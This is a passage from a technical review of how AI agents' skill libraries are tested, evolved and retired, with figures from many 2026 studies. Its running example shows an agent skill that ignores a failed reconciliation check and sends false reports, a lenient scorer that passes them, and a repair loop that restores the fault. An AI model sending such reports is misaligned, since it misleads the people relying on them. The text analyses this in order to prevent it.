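Yi and colleagues measured coverage for several ways of maintaining the suite:

| When the system rewrites the tests | Coverage | Most that one edit can cost (points) | Measured loss after 1,000 rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.71 | 29 | 10.6 |
| Every 50 rounds | 0.86 | 14 | 7.3 |
| After every update | 0.89 | 11 | 6.9 |

The last two columns differ in scope, since the bound covers one edit and the tasks that depend on one skill, while the measured loss covers all old tasks at the end of the run. Even so, the bound allows a larger loss from a single edit than the agent had over the entire run.

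Single edits give a closer comparison. With coverage of 0.86, the average accepted edit lowered the score on 4.0% of covered tasks and 18% of uncovered ones. That comes to 0.86 × 4.0% + 0.14 × 18%, or about 6% of all tasks, which is less than half the bound.

The bound assumes that covered tasks lose nothing, but in these figures they accounted for 58% of the losses. The panel of models sometimes misjudges an answer. The researchers also count a task as covered if it resembles the input of at least one test, and passing a test on one task does not guarantee success on a similar one. If a share e of covered tasks can still fail, the bound becomes 1 − coverage + e × coverage. With coverage of 0.86 and e at 4%, the bound rises from 14 points to about 17.

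If the suite never changed, the bound would hold for any number of edits, because the same tasks would stay protected. Rewriting the tests raises coverage, but the bound no longer holds across edits because the set of protected tasks changes. By the last rewrite, the suites covered only 78% of the kinds of behaviour they had covered at the start. Carrying over the critical tests each time raised this to 91% and slightly increased running time. The bound is therefore most useful as a reminder to look for damage among tasks that no test resembles.

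### Testing skills together

A skill can pass all its own tests and still fail when the agent loads another skill alongside it. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found such failures in skills trained as short blocks of numbers that a model reads like extra words. Each skill did one simple task, such as shifting the digits of a number or changing a field in a record.

Models averaged 88.2% to 100% correct, depending on the model and task, when they applied two skills in separate calls, but no more than 7.6% when they had to apply both in one call. Testing each skill alone would have admitted 70 of the 72 digit skills, but every pair of them interfered.

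Training a skill alongside its partners solved the problem only for those partners. Pairs trained this way reached median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3% on two models. When the researchers replaced each partner with another block that had learned the same operation and scored at least 90% alone, the medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. Repairing a failed pair could also destroy the edited skill. After training on eight examples of the combination, its median accuracy alone was between 0.9% and 23.0%. It stayed between 88.9% and 99.0% if the training also included the skill's original task.

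Agents' skills are mostly text, so these figures don't apply to them directly. The largest model did much better when the record-editing skills were written as documents with instructions and examples. In 17 of 29 pairs, it came within ten points of its score with separate calls. The skills in ten pairs still interfered with each other, including all six pairs in which the order of the steps mattered.

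Two papers from October 2026 study ordinary text skills that do the same job. *One Skill Too Many* takes skills installed in public projects, pairs each with a harmless skill for the same purpose, and measures which of the original skill's core functions the agent stops performing. *One Skill Takes Over* loads two such skills together and finds that most of the lost requirements do not contradict anything in the other skill's file, so a check for contradictory instructions would miss them. It also finds that a successful merge needs correct labels and one worked example that follows both skills, so combining the two texts is not enough.

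A library of 60 skills has 3,540 ordered pairs, which is too many to test. A maintainer can use the agent's logs to find the pairs it loads together and test those first. When someone replaces a skill, the maintainer can retest the skills that the agent usually loads with it.

Yi and colleagues tried a narrower remedy for skills that share code. When an evolution method edited two such skills in the same round and each was tested with its own suite, both worked afterwards in 71.2% of cases. Adding a test of the shared code after both edits raised this to 81.6%. The extra test caught 71% of the joint failures that the separate suites had missed, but only 52% when five skills changed together.

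### Repeated runs before and after an edit

*EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang et al., 2026) compares the old and new versions of a skill on the tasks it serves, with each version attempting every task three times. The check limits the number of stable regressions, which are tasks where the old version succeeds every time and the new one fails every time. This prevents a good edit from being rejected because of one unlucky run.

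The researchers audited 27 accepted edits to specialised skills on the household tasks in ALFWorld. None caused a stable regression, although eight caused at least one failure on a task that the old version had solved every time. The system had already screened these edits for stable regressions, so finding none is weaker evidence than it looks. The criterion is also lenient, because the new version must fail all three runs of a task. If an edit lowers the success rate on a task from 100% to 50%, that will happen only one time in eight.

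Weakening the check gives better evidence of its value. Without the limit on stable regressions, final scores fell in all nine combinations of benchmark and model, by 6.4 points on average. Using one run instead of three lowered eight of the nine scores and left the other unchanged, for an average loss of 4.6 points. Both rules therefore seem worth keeping, even though they let smaller losses through.

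### Do accepted skills work on new tasks?

An edit can pass its tests by fitting them too closely. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested six ways of writing skills on six benchmarks, all with the same model. They froze each finished skill before trying it on new tasks of the same kind.

Of the 36 finished skills, 21 raised the score on the tasks used to develop them. On new tasks, only five of those 21 kept the whole gain, thirteen kept part of it, and three kept none. With ten of the 36 skills, the agent scored lower than it did with no skill. The test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks, so one task could change a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points, and some skills may be in the wrong group by chance. But the largest shortfall, 15 points, is too big for one or two tasks to explain.

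Two edits from the same run both raised the development score, but only one raised the score on new tasks. The first added general checks on files and raised the development score by 2.5 points and the score on new tasks by 10. The second changed an instruction so that it required a summary file for every task, not only for tasks that need one. It raised the development score by 5 points but lowered the score on new tasks by 5.

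A model that read only the text of these edits predicted that both would do harm. Across 45 edits, its predictions correlated weakly with the real effects on spreadsheet tasks and not at all with those on biomedical tasks. It was much better at ranking finished skills, matching the test results in 86% of pairs. Piao and colleagues conclude that a single edit has to be run before anyone can judge it.

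Results are better when the tests differ from the tasks that prompted the edit, or when the agent completes the tests without help. In *Science CUA*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) developed skills for scientific software on 108 tasks. After each proposed change, the agent repeated the task in a fresh session, with the software reset and no record of earlier attempts or of the reason for the change. The system kept the change only if the agent succeeded. On 168 separate tasks using the same six programs, the revised library raised average success from 44.7% to 54.6% with Grok-4.6 and from 57.2% to 65.8% with GPT-5.5. The experiment supports the procedure as a whole, but it didn't test the effect of the fresh session separately.

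A skill that needs repeated repair may be less reliable on related tasks. In Yi and colleagues' system, skills that passed their tests at the first attempt later passed 91.8% of tests on related kinds of task that the repairs had not involved, compared with 85.6% for skills that needed all three repairs.

### When the tests protect the flaw

A trace test could catch the flaw in the sales report skill if it required the comparison with the ledger to succeed before the agent sent the report. Testing only that the comparison ran would not be enough, because the skill runs it but ignores a failure.

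A suite built from past runs is unlikely to contain that test. Outcome tests come from runs that the scorer passed, and it passed the March and April runs, when the totals disagreed. The tests from those runs would therefore require a complete report to arrive on time. If an earlier run had stopped at the mismatch and missed the deadline, the scorer would have recorded a failure, and the system could have turned that failure into a negative test that forbids stopping.

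Even if the model that writes the tests proposes the right one, Yi and colleagues' system discards it. The system tries every new test on the current version of the skill and keeps only those that the skill passes. The current skill sends the report despite the mismatch, so it fails this test. The rule stops the system from treating accepted behaviour as a defect, but in this case the accepted behaviour is defective.

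Suppose someone corrects step 3 of the skill to read "If the comparison fails, stop and ask the finance team." On the March task, the corrected skill sends no report, so the outcome test fails. The repair message to the evolution method then states that a report should have arrived, and the easiest way to produce one is to put the old step back.

Yi and colleagues measured this problem by recording the faulty output of 60 skills as correct and then proposing the right fix for each. The suites blocked 31% of the fixes, and in 9% of cases the repair loop restored the fault. A further rule retires an outcome test if a candidate contradicts the test but matches a reference answer known to be correct. This cut the two rates to 8% and 2%. The rule cannot help the sales skill, because that skill's scorer has no reference answer for the figures.

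Measuring how many of the skill's instructions the tests exercise would not help either. One of those instructions is to skip a failed comparison, so a suite with full coverage would include a run that skips one.

The missing test has to come from outside the skill's history, for example from a company rule that no report goes out until its total matches the ledger. The maintainer must also be able to add the test even though the current version of the skill fails it. A metamorphic test would work without anyone knowing the correct total. The maintainer takes a month in which the figures match and removes one order from a copy of the ledger. The test passes only if the agent no longer sends the report.

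The agent should take this test with a dummy email account, because nobody can recall a sent message. Automatic test suites also do worst at catching faults that involve irreversible actions. Yi and colleagues planted edits that triggered such an action, such as sending something before checking it, and their system missed 47% of these edits.

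## How much evidence should retiring a harmful skill take?

Regression tests can block a bad edit, but a maintainer still has to decide what to do with a skill already in the library that often fails. The agent may lose a good skill that failed by chance if the maintainer retires it after a few failures, but may go on following a harmful one if the maintainer waits to be certain.

### Library drift

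Zhang and colleagues use the term library drift for a library that makes an agent worse than it would be with no skills at all. On a fixed mix of tasks, drift means:

expected pass rate with the library < expected pass rate without skills

Library drift differs from capability erosion, which is measured against the agent's own past performance. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% on its old tasks has suffered capability erosion, but its library has not drifted if the model would pass only 50% of those tasks without the library.

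A library can drift because unchecked skills pile up or because a maintainer removes useful skills faster than the agent writes new ones.

### The Ratchet recipe

*Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to prevent both problems. In each round, the agent attempts a set of training tasks with at most one skill per task, and a model labels each failure with a short description. When three failures from the last six rounds share a description, the model writes a skill to prevent that kind of failure. The model follows a one-page guide that requires, for example, every skill to name a concrete check to make before returning an answer.

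The system then scores each skill on the runs in which the agent used it:

score = (successes − failures) / trials

The system scores each skill by subtracting its failures from its successes and dividing by the number of trials. Once a skill has had 100 trials, the system retires it if its score is −0.10 or lower, which means a pass rate of 45% or lower. The library can hold 50 active skills. When a new one would exceed that cap, the system removes the skill with the lowest score, however few trials it has had.

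Zhang and colleagues tested this on short Python programming problems. They discarded the problems that Claude Opus 4.7 had solved in all five trial runs and drew 100 from the rest, using 60 for learning and 40 to measure progress. The same model wrote the answers, the failure labels and the skills. It wrote each answer in one attempt, without running the code. They ran each condition three times, for 100 rounds each time.

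With the full recipe, the pass rate on the 40 test problems rose from 0.258 in the first round to an average of 0.584 over the last ten rounds. The change shown in the table is the average of the last ten rounds minus the average of the first ten.

| Condition | Change in pass rate | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | +0.328 | 50 |
| Skills written but never used (control) | +0.002 | 42 |
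| Agent always gets the closest search match | +0.077 | 42 |
| No writing guide | +0.187 | 50 |
| Harsh retirement | −0.019 | 2 |
| Similar failure labels not merged | +0.374 | 50 |
| New skills allowed for failures already covered | +0.363 | 50 |
| Cap of 100 skills | +0.317 | 100 |
| Writing guide updated every ten rounds | +0.372 | 50 |

The skills clearly helped, and the writing guide accounted for a large part of the gain. Having a model decide whether any skill suited the problem, instead of always using the closest match, also helped. Doubling the cap made little difference to the average, but the three runs varied widely, from +0.172 to +0.440.

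No condition removed the cap or turned off only retirement, so the experiment doesn't show that an unlimited library would have drifted, or how much of the gain came from retiring skills.

The cap may have removed many of the skills reported as retired. By the end of a run, an average of 89 skills had left the active library. The agent had used a skill about 7,200 times, counting both training and test problems, so at most 72 skills could have reached 100 trials. The cap must have removed at least 17 of the 89, and probably more, since some of those 7,200 uses were of the 50 skills still active.

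Zhang and colleagues also tried the recipe on 150 software-repair tasks with the coding agent Claude Code. The average pass rate was 0.65 in the first round and 0.87 in the best of 20 rounds. This probably overstates the improvement, because the best of many noisy rounds is usually a lucky one. In the programming experiment, the control's best round was nine points above its first, even though the control didn't improve overall.

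### What harsh retirement shows

Harsh retirement left only two active skills and ended slightly below the control. Zhang and colleagues conclude that acting on too little evidence did harm, because a skill can easily do badly in 20 trials by chance.

But the harsh condition changed two settings at once. It cut the minimum from 100 trials to 20 and raised the threshold from −0.10 to 0, so a skill had to pass more than half of its trials to stay. The next table shows how each change affects the chance that the system retires a skill as soon as the skill reaches the minimum number of trials, using two hypothetical skills with true pass rates of 60% and 40%.

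| Rule | Skill that passes 60% | Skill that passes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trials, −0.10 (default) | 0.2% | 87% |
| 100 trials, 0 | 3% | 98% |
| 20 trials, −0.10 | 13% | 76% |
| 20 trials, 0 (harsh) | 24% | 87% |

Both changes make the system more likely to retire the better skill. Cutting the number of trials has the larger effect in this example. But the experiment has no results for the two middle rows, so it can't show which change emptied the library.

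The evidence that harsh retirement did harm, rather than just removing the benefit, is also weak. The three runs with harsh retirement changed by −0.005, −0.027 and −0.025, and the three control runs by +0.003, −0.005 and +0.008. The best harsh run matched the worst control run, and the averages differ by only about 0.02.

### A score without a baseline

The table above shows that, under the default threshold, more trials make the system more likely to retire the skill that passes 40% of its tasks. Retiring it would be right if the agent passed 50% of those tasks without it. But if the agent passed 26% without it, roughly the rate at which Opus 4.7 started, the skill raises success by 14 points. The system still retires it, because its score is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20.

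The score measures how often the agent succeeds with a skill, not how much the skill contributes. *Beyond Gain* also classes this rule as one that uses only runs with the skill. On easy tasks, the rule can make the opposite error and keep a harmful skill, since a skill that lowers the pass rate from 90% to 60% still scores +0.20.

In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), a small model passed 32 of 120 runs without a skill (26.7%) and 51 of 120 with a curated one (42.5%). If timeouts count as failures, the skill would score (51 − 69) / 120 = −0.15, low enough for Ratchet to retire it even though the model passed more runs with it. The 95% intervals for the two pass rates overlap, so even 120 runs per condition leave some doubt about how much the skill helped.

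Other systems use a baseline. *Skill-Pro* (2026) measures how much better or worse the agent does than expected while a skill is active, and removes skills whose average advantage is zero or less. *EvoMoSkill* compares a skill's current success on fixed tasks with its success when it entered the library, and retires the skill if a decline persists. This check can detect a skill that has become worse, but not one that was harmful from the start, because the baseline would already reflect the harm.

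A very low success-rate threshold avoids most wrongful retirements without needing a baseline, but it also keeps many harmful skills. *SkillMentor* (2026) removes a skill only when the agent succeeds in fewer than 5% of the tasks for which it retrieved that skill, so it would keep a skill that cut success from 90% to 10%.

### Testing skills at random during training

Some skills serve harder tasks than others, so subtracting one overall pass rate from every skill's score wouldn't be enough. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by leaving skills out at random. Its system, TrackRL, trains a small model by rewarding successful attempts, and the model attempts each task eight times. In most of these attempts, each retrieved skill independently has a 50% chance of being shown to the model.

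For each skill, TrackRL takes attempts at the same task and subtracts the success rate without the skill from the success rate with it. The separate coin tosses stop a useless skill from getting lasting credit for appearing alongside a good one. TrackRL averages these differences over many tasks, giving more weight to recent comparisons and to those with an even split between attempts with and without the skill.

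It removes a skill as harmful only if it has at least ten comparisons and:

estimated effect + 2 × standard error < 0

If the estimated effect is −0.11 and the standard error is 0.05, the estimate plus two standard errors is −0.01, and the skill is retired. If the standard error is 0.06, the sum is +0.01, and the skill stays until there is more evidence. The most extreme estimates tended to come from skills with few comparisons, and most moved towards zero as evidence accumulated. A rule that removed the lowest-scoring skill would therefore often pick one that had been tested too little.

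For the same reason, TrackRL's cap on library size is flexible. When the library exceeds the cap, the system removes only skills that have had ten comparisons and show no benefit. If no skills meet both conditions, the library stays over the cap.

On 128 simulated household tasks, the model succeeded 78.1% of the time with TrackRL. When the system included or withheld all the retrieved skills together, so that it couldn't tell their effects apart, success fell to 61.7%. When it never removed a skill, success was 71.9%, a difference from TrackRL that could be chance with so few tasks. TrackRL also rarely removed a skill as harmful, so these results barely test its rule for doing so.

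The method suits training, where a failed attempt does no damage. To use it, an agent doing real work would have to go without a useful skill about half the time, so a maintainer would normally run the comparison on copies of past tasks instead.

### What the guarantee permits

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee that their system can't fall too far below the pass rate without skills. The largest loss it permits is:

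permitted loss = retirement threshold + margin of error + number of skills × δ

Here δ is the chance that a skill's score is off by more than the margin of error. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any independent results that stay within a fixed range:

margin = range × √(ln(2/δ) / (2 × trials))

Each trial counts as +1 or −1, so the range is 2. With 100 trials and the paper's δ of 0.001, the margin is 2 × √(7.6 / 200) ≈ 0.39. For 50 skills, the permitted loss is 0.10 + 0.39 + 50 × 0.001 = 0.54.

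The pass rate without skills was only 0.258, so it can't fall by more than that, and a guarantee that it won't fall by more than 0.54 is empty. The paper uses a range of 1, which gives a margin of 0.20 and a permitted loss of 0.35, but 0.35 is also more than 0.258.

The proof also treats the score as an estimate of the difference between the pass rates with and without the skill, although the score never uses the pass rate without it. And the proof covers only skills that have had 100 trials. In the experiment, about 7,200 uses were spread over 139 skills, an average of 52 each, so many of them were probably active without ever reaching 100.

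The rule does support a weaker claim. If a skill has passed more than 45 of its first 100 trials, its true pass rate on such tasks is very likely above about 25%. That would be reassuring if the agent passed only 10% of those tasks without the skill, but not if it passed 70%.

### How many trials are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality can also be turned round to find how many trials a given precision requires:

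trials = range² × ln(2/δ) / (2 × margin²)

Measuring a score to within 0.10 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) takes 4 × 3.69 / (2 × 0.01), or about 740 trials. Ratchet's minimum is 100. The inequality gives a conservative estimate because it assumes little about the results. The usual approximation for pass-or-fail results, shown in the last column for the least favourable pass rate, gives about half as many trials.

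| Margin in the score | Same margin in the pass rate | Trials (Hoeffding) | Trials (usual approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.20 | ±10 points | 185 | 97 |
| ±0.10 | ±5 points | 738 | 385 |
| ±0.05 | ±2.5 points | 2,952 | 1,537 |

These figures are for the score, which has no baseline. Measuring a skill's gain to within ten points takes up to 193 runs with the skill and another 193 without it, by the usual approximation.

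An agent that uses a skill 30 times a day reaches 740 trials in 25 days. The invented sales report skill runs once a month, so it would need more than 61 years, and even Ratchet's minimum of 100 trials would take more than eight years. Lowering the minimum for rare skills doesn't solve the problem, because after ten trials the 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality is ±0.86 on a scale from −1 to 1.

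Requiring a high minimum number of uses before removal protects a rarely used skill almost indefinitely, even if it is harmful, while a low minimum removes it almost at random. *Self-Evolving Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Tool-Augmented Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that needs a minimum number of uses before it can remove a skill for its error rate, and has a separate limit on how long a skill can go unused. But the limit on disuse could remove the only skill for a yearly task.

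A maintainer who can't wait for enough real uses can make test tasks and run them in a copy of the agent's environment. Making several different tasks is better than repeating one. *Beyond Gain* gives estimates for a related decision, whether a model's unaided score is above a threshold. Running one task three times led to the wrong decision for 16.1% of skills, and running it nine times lowered this only to 15.2%. Running three different tasks once each lowered it to 11.4%. Repeating a task averages out random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct for a task that is unusually easy or hard.

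### Failures the scorer doesn't see

More trials don't help if the scorer passes too much bad work. *The Blind Curator* (2026) studies this problem in report writing, where there is often no reference answer, so a model has to judge the result. The researchers deliberately corrupted the judge's verdicts. Retirement still worked when the errors went equally in both directions. But when the judge passed enough failures, retirement based on scores stopped, and no amount of data could restore it.

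A judge that passes failed tasks can keep a harmful skill above Ratchet's default retirement threshold of −0.10. Suppose the agent truly passes 20% of tasks with the skill, and the judge also passes 40% of the failures. The recorded pass rate is 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.52, which gives a score of +0.04, so the system keeps the skill. More trials would measure the inflated pass rate more precisely but wouldn't correct it. If the judge passed more than 45% of failures, even a skill that never worked would normally stay.

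Average quality didn't always fall when retirement stopped, so a maintainer might not notice that harmful skills were no longer being retired. *The Blind Curator* recommends planting known defects in sample work before the agent goes into use and counting how many the judge misses.

The sales report skill has this problem. In the earlier example, the scorer passed 45 of its 50 reports, including ten with unreconciled figures, for a score of +0.80. If the finance team found one of those ten and someone changed its result to a failure, the score would drop only to +0.76.

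### The cost of each mistake

No single level of certainty suits every skill, because the two possible mistakes can have very different costs. Let q be the probability that a skill is harmful, given the evidence so far. Let R be the cost of retiring it if it is good, and K the cost of keeping it if it is harmful. Retiring it has the lower expected cost when:

q > R / (R + K)

Suppose it would cost £200 to replace a good skill and £1,800 to keep a harmful one. The maintainer should retire the skill once the probability of harm exceeds 200 / (200 + 1,800), or 10%. If the skill holds the only record of how a company codes its refunds, the costs might be the other way round, and the maintainer should wait until the probability exceeds 90%.

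*Beyond Gain* also weights the two mistakes separately when deciding whether a model can do without a skill. It assumes that wrongly retiring a skill is usually at least as bad as wrongly keeping it, partly because the agent stops using a retired skill and so produces no further results that could correct the mistake. That is a reasonable default for a skill that may merely be useless, but wrongly keeping a skill that may do damage can easily be worse than wrongly retiring it.

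Waiting for more evidence also lets a harmful skill keep causing failures. If a skill lowers the pass rate by 30 points, collecting 100 trials in real work causes about 30 extra failures. That may be acceptable to get better evidence if the failures are spelling mistakes in internal notes, but not if they are wrong payments.

Quarantining a skill requires much less evidence than retiring it because a quarantine is reversible. If a day's quarantine costs £10 and keeping a harmful skill still costs £1,800, quarantine is worthwhile once the probability that the skill is harmful exceeds 10 / 1,810, or about 0.6%. The maintainer can use that day to run tests and then apply the stricter rule for retirement.

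### When one failure is enough

A severe failure can justify a hold because of the harm it does and because it can be much stronger evidence of a flaw than an ordinary failure. In another invented example, 1% of skills have a flaw that can send private data to the wrong person. A skill with the flaw leaks data once in 100 runs, and any other skill does so once in 100,000. Because a leak is 1,000 times as likely with a flawed skill, a single leak raises the probability that the skill is flawed from 1% to about 91%.

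Now suppose 1% of skills are mediocre, so that the agent fails 50% of its tasks with them instead of 40%. After 100 runs with 50 failures, the probability that a skill is one of these rises from 1% to only about 7%. It would take around 340 runs with the same failure rate to shift the odds as much as the one leak did.

A long record without a severe failure proves little. A flaw that causes a leak once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of not showing up in 100 trials. If each leak costs £50,000, the skill costs an average of £50 per run, even if its score is excellent.

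A maintainer can therefore set different rules for different kinds of failure. *Reflect After Failure* (2026), which describes agents for spatial tasks, suspends a skill if it doesn't meet the requirements of its task or if its code runs successfully less than 90% of the time. It suspends a skill for low task success only when there are enough runs to support that decision. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) weights failures by cause when deciding which links between tools to remove. A request refused because of a rate limit counts as 0.1 of a failure, while a fault in the link itself counts as 1.0 to 1.5.

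Neither scheme ranks failures by how much damage they do, but a maintainer could add such a ranking. The one false sales report that the finance team found would then be enough to put the skill on hold, even before the score fell. The trajectory would show whether the agent was following the skill when it skipped the reconciliation check. If it was, the maintainer could keep the skill on hold while rerunning that month with and without the skill in a copy of the company's systems.

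## When does a model no longer need a skill?

A skill that works well can still become unnecessary if a newer model already knows what it teaches. Keeping it takes up room in search results and in the model's prompt for no benefit. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* treats a skill as no longer necessary when the model starts passing the skill's tests without it.

A maintainer can retire a skill as unnecessary if tests show that the model can do the work without it. This result applies only to the model tested, so a skill retired for a strong model can stay in the library for a weaker one. Removing a skill as harmful requires different evidence, namely that the agent does worse with the skill than without it.

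### Three states and two scores

*Beyond Gain* studies this decision for public skill collections, where one file may serve many models. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on a task, with and without the skill. They treated scores of at least 0.7 as high and scores below 0.4 as low.

| With the skill | Without it | State | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The skill works | Keep it |
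| High | High | Internalised: the model can do without the skill | Retire it for this model |
| Low | Low | Uncovered: neither the model nor the skill delivers the ability | Repair it or keep it for other models |

Calling a skill "internalised" does not mean that the model learned it from the skill's file. Training skills into a model's weights is a separate matter. Of the 844 skills in the main analysis, 198 worked, 271 were internalised and 73 were uncovered. Seven lowered a high score to a low one, and the other 295 had at least one score between the two thresholds.

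### Why a gain of zero is ambiguous

In this set, 82 skills scored 1 both with and without the skill, and 18 scored 0 both ways. Their gains are the same:

1 − 1 = 0 and 0 − 0 = 0

A rule based only on the gain has to treat all 100 skills alike. It must either retire them all, which wrongly records that the model has 18 abilities it lacks, or keep 82 skills the model can do without.

The first proposition in *Beyond Gain* extends this to any measure that is zero whenever the two scores are equal. These measures include the difference between the scores, the logarithm of their ratio, and the leave-one-out effect on a task that uses one skill. None of them can distinguish a skill with two equally high scores from one with two equally low scores. Replacing one such measure with another therefore doesn't solve the problem. The rule also has to take into account how high at least one of the scores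 is.

Running the same task more times can make a rule more likely to retire a skill wrongly. Suppose an agent passes a task 10% of the time, with or without the skill, and the rule retires the skill if the two measured pass rates differ by less than 0.10. The rule retires the skill 59% of the time with three runs each way, and about 97% of the time with 100. The skill's true gain is zero, so the measured difference is more likely to fall below 0.10 as runs are added, even though the agent still fails the task 90% of the time.

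When a skill doesn't change the result, the model may have succeeded both with and without it or fallen short both times, and both cases are common. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public programming skills on ten tasks each, with four combinations of model and harness. In 2,711 of the 3,920 pairs of runs, the result was the same with and without the skill. Both runs passed every check in 1,313 of these pairs, and both passed the same incomplete set of checks in the other 1,398. Some of those incomplete sets may have been nearly complete, so 1,398 is not a count of skills the models lacked.

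A skill with an average gain near zero can also help on some tasks and hurt on others. In *Not All Skills Help*, one skill included an instruction to match names to contacts before requesting a payment. Its average effect was −0.03, but the estimates ranged from +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses to −0.67 on tasks that involved a single app. Each estimate came from only 12 runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. A skill like this needs narrower conditions for its use, so the system tries to split such skills into two versions before it retires any.

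### Measuring what the model can do alone

Public skills usually come without tests, so in *Beyond Gain* a model wrote a task from each skill. The task format comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026), where each task has a hidden list of requirements for another model to grade. The task states the goal but leaves out what the skill teaches. For example, if a skill taught a company's refund codes, the task might supply a list of refunds and ask for a ledger file without giving the codes.

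Another model then reads the requirements and keeps those that a competent engineer couldn't reliably meet without information from the skill. For example, it would keep "each refund has the right code" and drop "the ledger file exists". In the main set, it kept 69.2% of the requirements.

The unaided score is the average share of the remaining requirements that the model meets in three runs without the skill. If eight requirements remain and the model meets six, seven and eight of them in the three runs, the score is 21/24, or 0.875. The unaided-score rule retires a skill when the score is 0.8 or above.

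A model may also score high unaided because the task is too easy to test the skill. The validity check therefore runs other models on the same task with and without the skill. The high score counts only if at least one of them scores more than 0.1 higher with the skill, which is evidence that the task calls for something the skill provides. Only 52.6% of the tasks with unaided scores of 0.8 or more passed, so nearly half of the apparent successes were not good evidence that a model could do without the skill.

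The check can wrongly reject a task if all the other models can already handle the material, so including a weaker model helps. Because the check applies to the task as a whole, some easy requirements can remain. For example, one skill banned "any", a catch-all data type in the programming language TypeScript, but the model never used it anyway. All four models in the study met 10.0% of the retained requirements in every run without the skill.

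The full procedure for one skill and one model is:

1. Measure the unaided score. If it is within 0.2 of the threshold, add two more tasks and average the results.
2. If the score is at least 0.8, apply the validity check. If the task passes, retire the skill for this model in a way that can be reversed. If it fails, write a new task and start again, and if that fails too, keep the skill without a verdict.
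3. If the score is below 0.4, test the model with the skill as well. If that score is also below 0.4, keep the skill but flag it for repair.
4. Keep the skill in all other cases.

The extra tasks in the first step matter because the choice of task accounted for 39% of the variation in single-run scores, more than the skill (34%) or chance differences between runs (27%). Adding tasks only for skills near the threshold reduced the estimated share of wrong verdicts to 11.1% and used three quarters of the resources needed to add them for every skill.

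### What published gain rules retire

Several published systems use the gain to decide when to drop a skill. Two do so while training a small model to work without skills. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) treats a gain near zero as a sign of internalisation, and stops using the skills for a type of task when their smoothed gain falls too low. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps only skills with a gain above zero, and lowers the number allowed until none remain. *Not All Skills Help* gives a rule for libraries, which retires a skill if its average gain is within 0.10 of zero.

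*Beyond Gain* applied simplified versions of these rules to its 844 skills, using the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B to do the tasks. The first three rows of the table correspond to the three systems, in that order. The fourth row adds a minimum score to the library rule. This is in line with Shaposhnikov and colleagues, who suggested removing a skill when the agent solves its task both with and without the skill and the difference is negligible.

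| Retire the skill if | All skills retired | Uncovered skills retired | Internalised skills retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain is below 0 | 9.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% |
| Gain is 0 or below | 25.0% | 53.4% | 45.4% |
| Gain is within 0.10 of zero | 27.8% | 57.5% | 61.3% |
| Gain is within 0.10 of zero and the score with the skill is at least 0.7 | 19.8% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Unaided score is at least 0.8 | 26.4% | 0% | 77.1% |

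The library rule retired more than half of the uncovered skills. With the three other models, it retired 58.9% to 65.4% of uncovered skills.

The two zeros in the table follow from the definitions. An uncovered skill has both scores below 0.4, so a rule that requires either score to be at least 0.7 can never retire one.

The comparison also puts the published rules at a disadvantage, because they were designed for other purposes. *Not All Skills Help* averages a skill's effect over 15 tasks, but this test gave each skill only one task, so the system's step for splitting skills could not run. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, also use the gain during training, but state that retiring a skill does not show that the model has internalised it. Their system retires a skill only after it has had enough use and has shown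 a low gain several times in a row. When they ran Lu and colleagues' method on household tasks, the success rate fell from 92.2% to 76.6% soon after the method withdrew the last skill.

### Testing the verdicts on a second task

A fairer test uses one task to establish a skill's state and another to decide whether to retire it. *Beyond Gain* did this for 124 skills that had two tasks each, using each task in both roles. This gave 29 decisions about skills classed as uncovered on the other task. The library gain rule retired the skill in 45% of them and the unaided-score rule in 14%. The interval for the difference is wide, from 7 to 52 percentage points, because there were so few cases. The unaided-score rule no longer has a perfect record, because a model can do well on one task and fail another that needs the same skill.

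The researchers also used Cohen's kappa to measure how consistently each rule gave the same verdict on both tasks. Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.42 for the unaided-score rule and 0.23 for the gain rule. The unaided-score rule was more consistent, but its agreement was still modest, so a verdict based on one task should be easy to reverse.

With the minimum score added, the gain rule worked at least as well on both measures. It retired the skill in 7% of the 29 decisions and had a kappa of 0.47. In the main set, it also kept 49 internalised skills that the unaided-score rule retired, and 39 of these still raised the model's score by at least 0.1. A maintainer who wants the best results might prefer to keep them, while one who only needs the model to manage alone could retire them. The unaided-score rule takes fewer runs to apply, since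 it needs runs with the skill only to find uncovered skills.

### Deleting the skills on SkillsBench

The researchers next applied the rules to skills from SkillsBench. They wrote a separate test task for each skill, and 59 of these tasks passed the validity check and did not reveal any answers. The unaided-score rule retired 18 of the 59 skills. The original library gain rule, which counts each run only as a pass or a failure, retired 31.

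In 28 of those 31 cases, no run met every requirement, with or without the skill. Both pass rates were therefore zero, and the rule retired the skill. But the model met some of the requirements without the skill, scoring 0.555 on average, and the skills still raised its scores. A pass rate of zero is more likely when a task has many requirements. If a run has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of eight requirements, it meets all eight 17% of the time (0.8⁸), and all six runs in a set of six will miss at least one requirement about a third of the time.

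The researchers then deleted the retired skills and ran the benchmark's own tasks. Deleting the skills chosen by the unaided-score rule raised the average score by 0.2 points (interval −2.4 to +2.7), and deleting those chosen by the gain rule lowered it by 0.6 points (interval −3.1 to +1.7). Deleting all the skills lowered it by 19.1 points, so the benchmark could detect a large loss.

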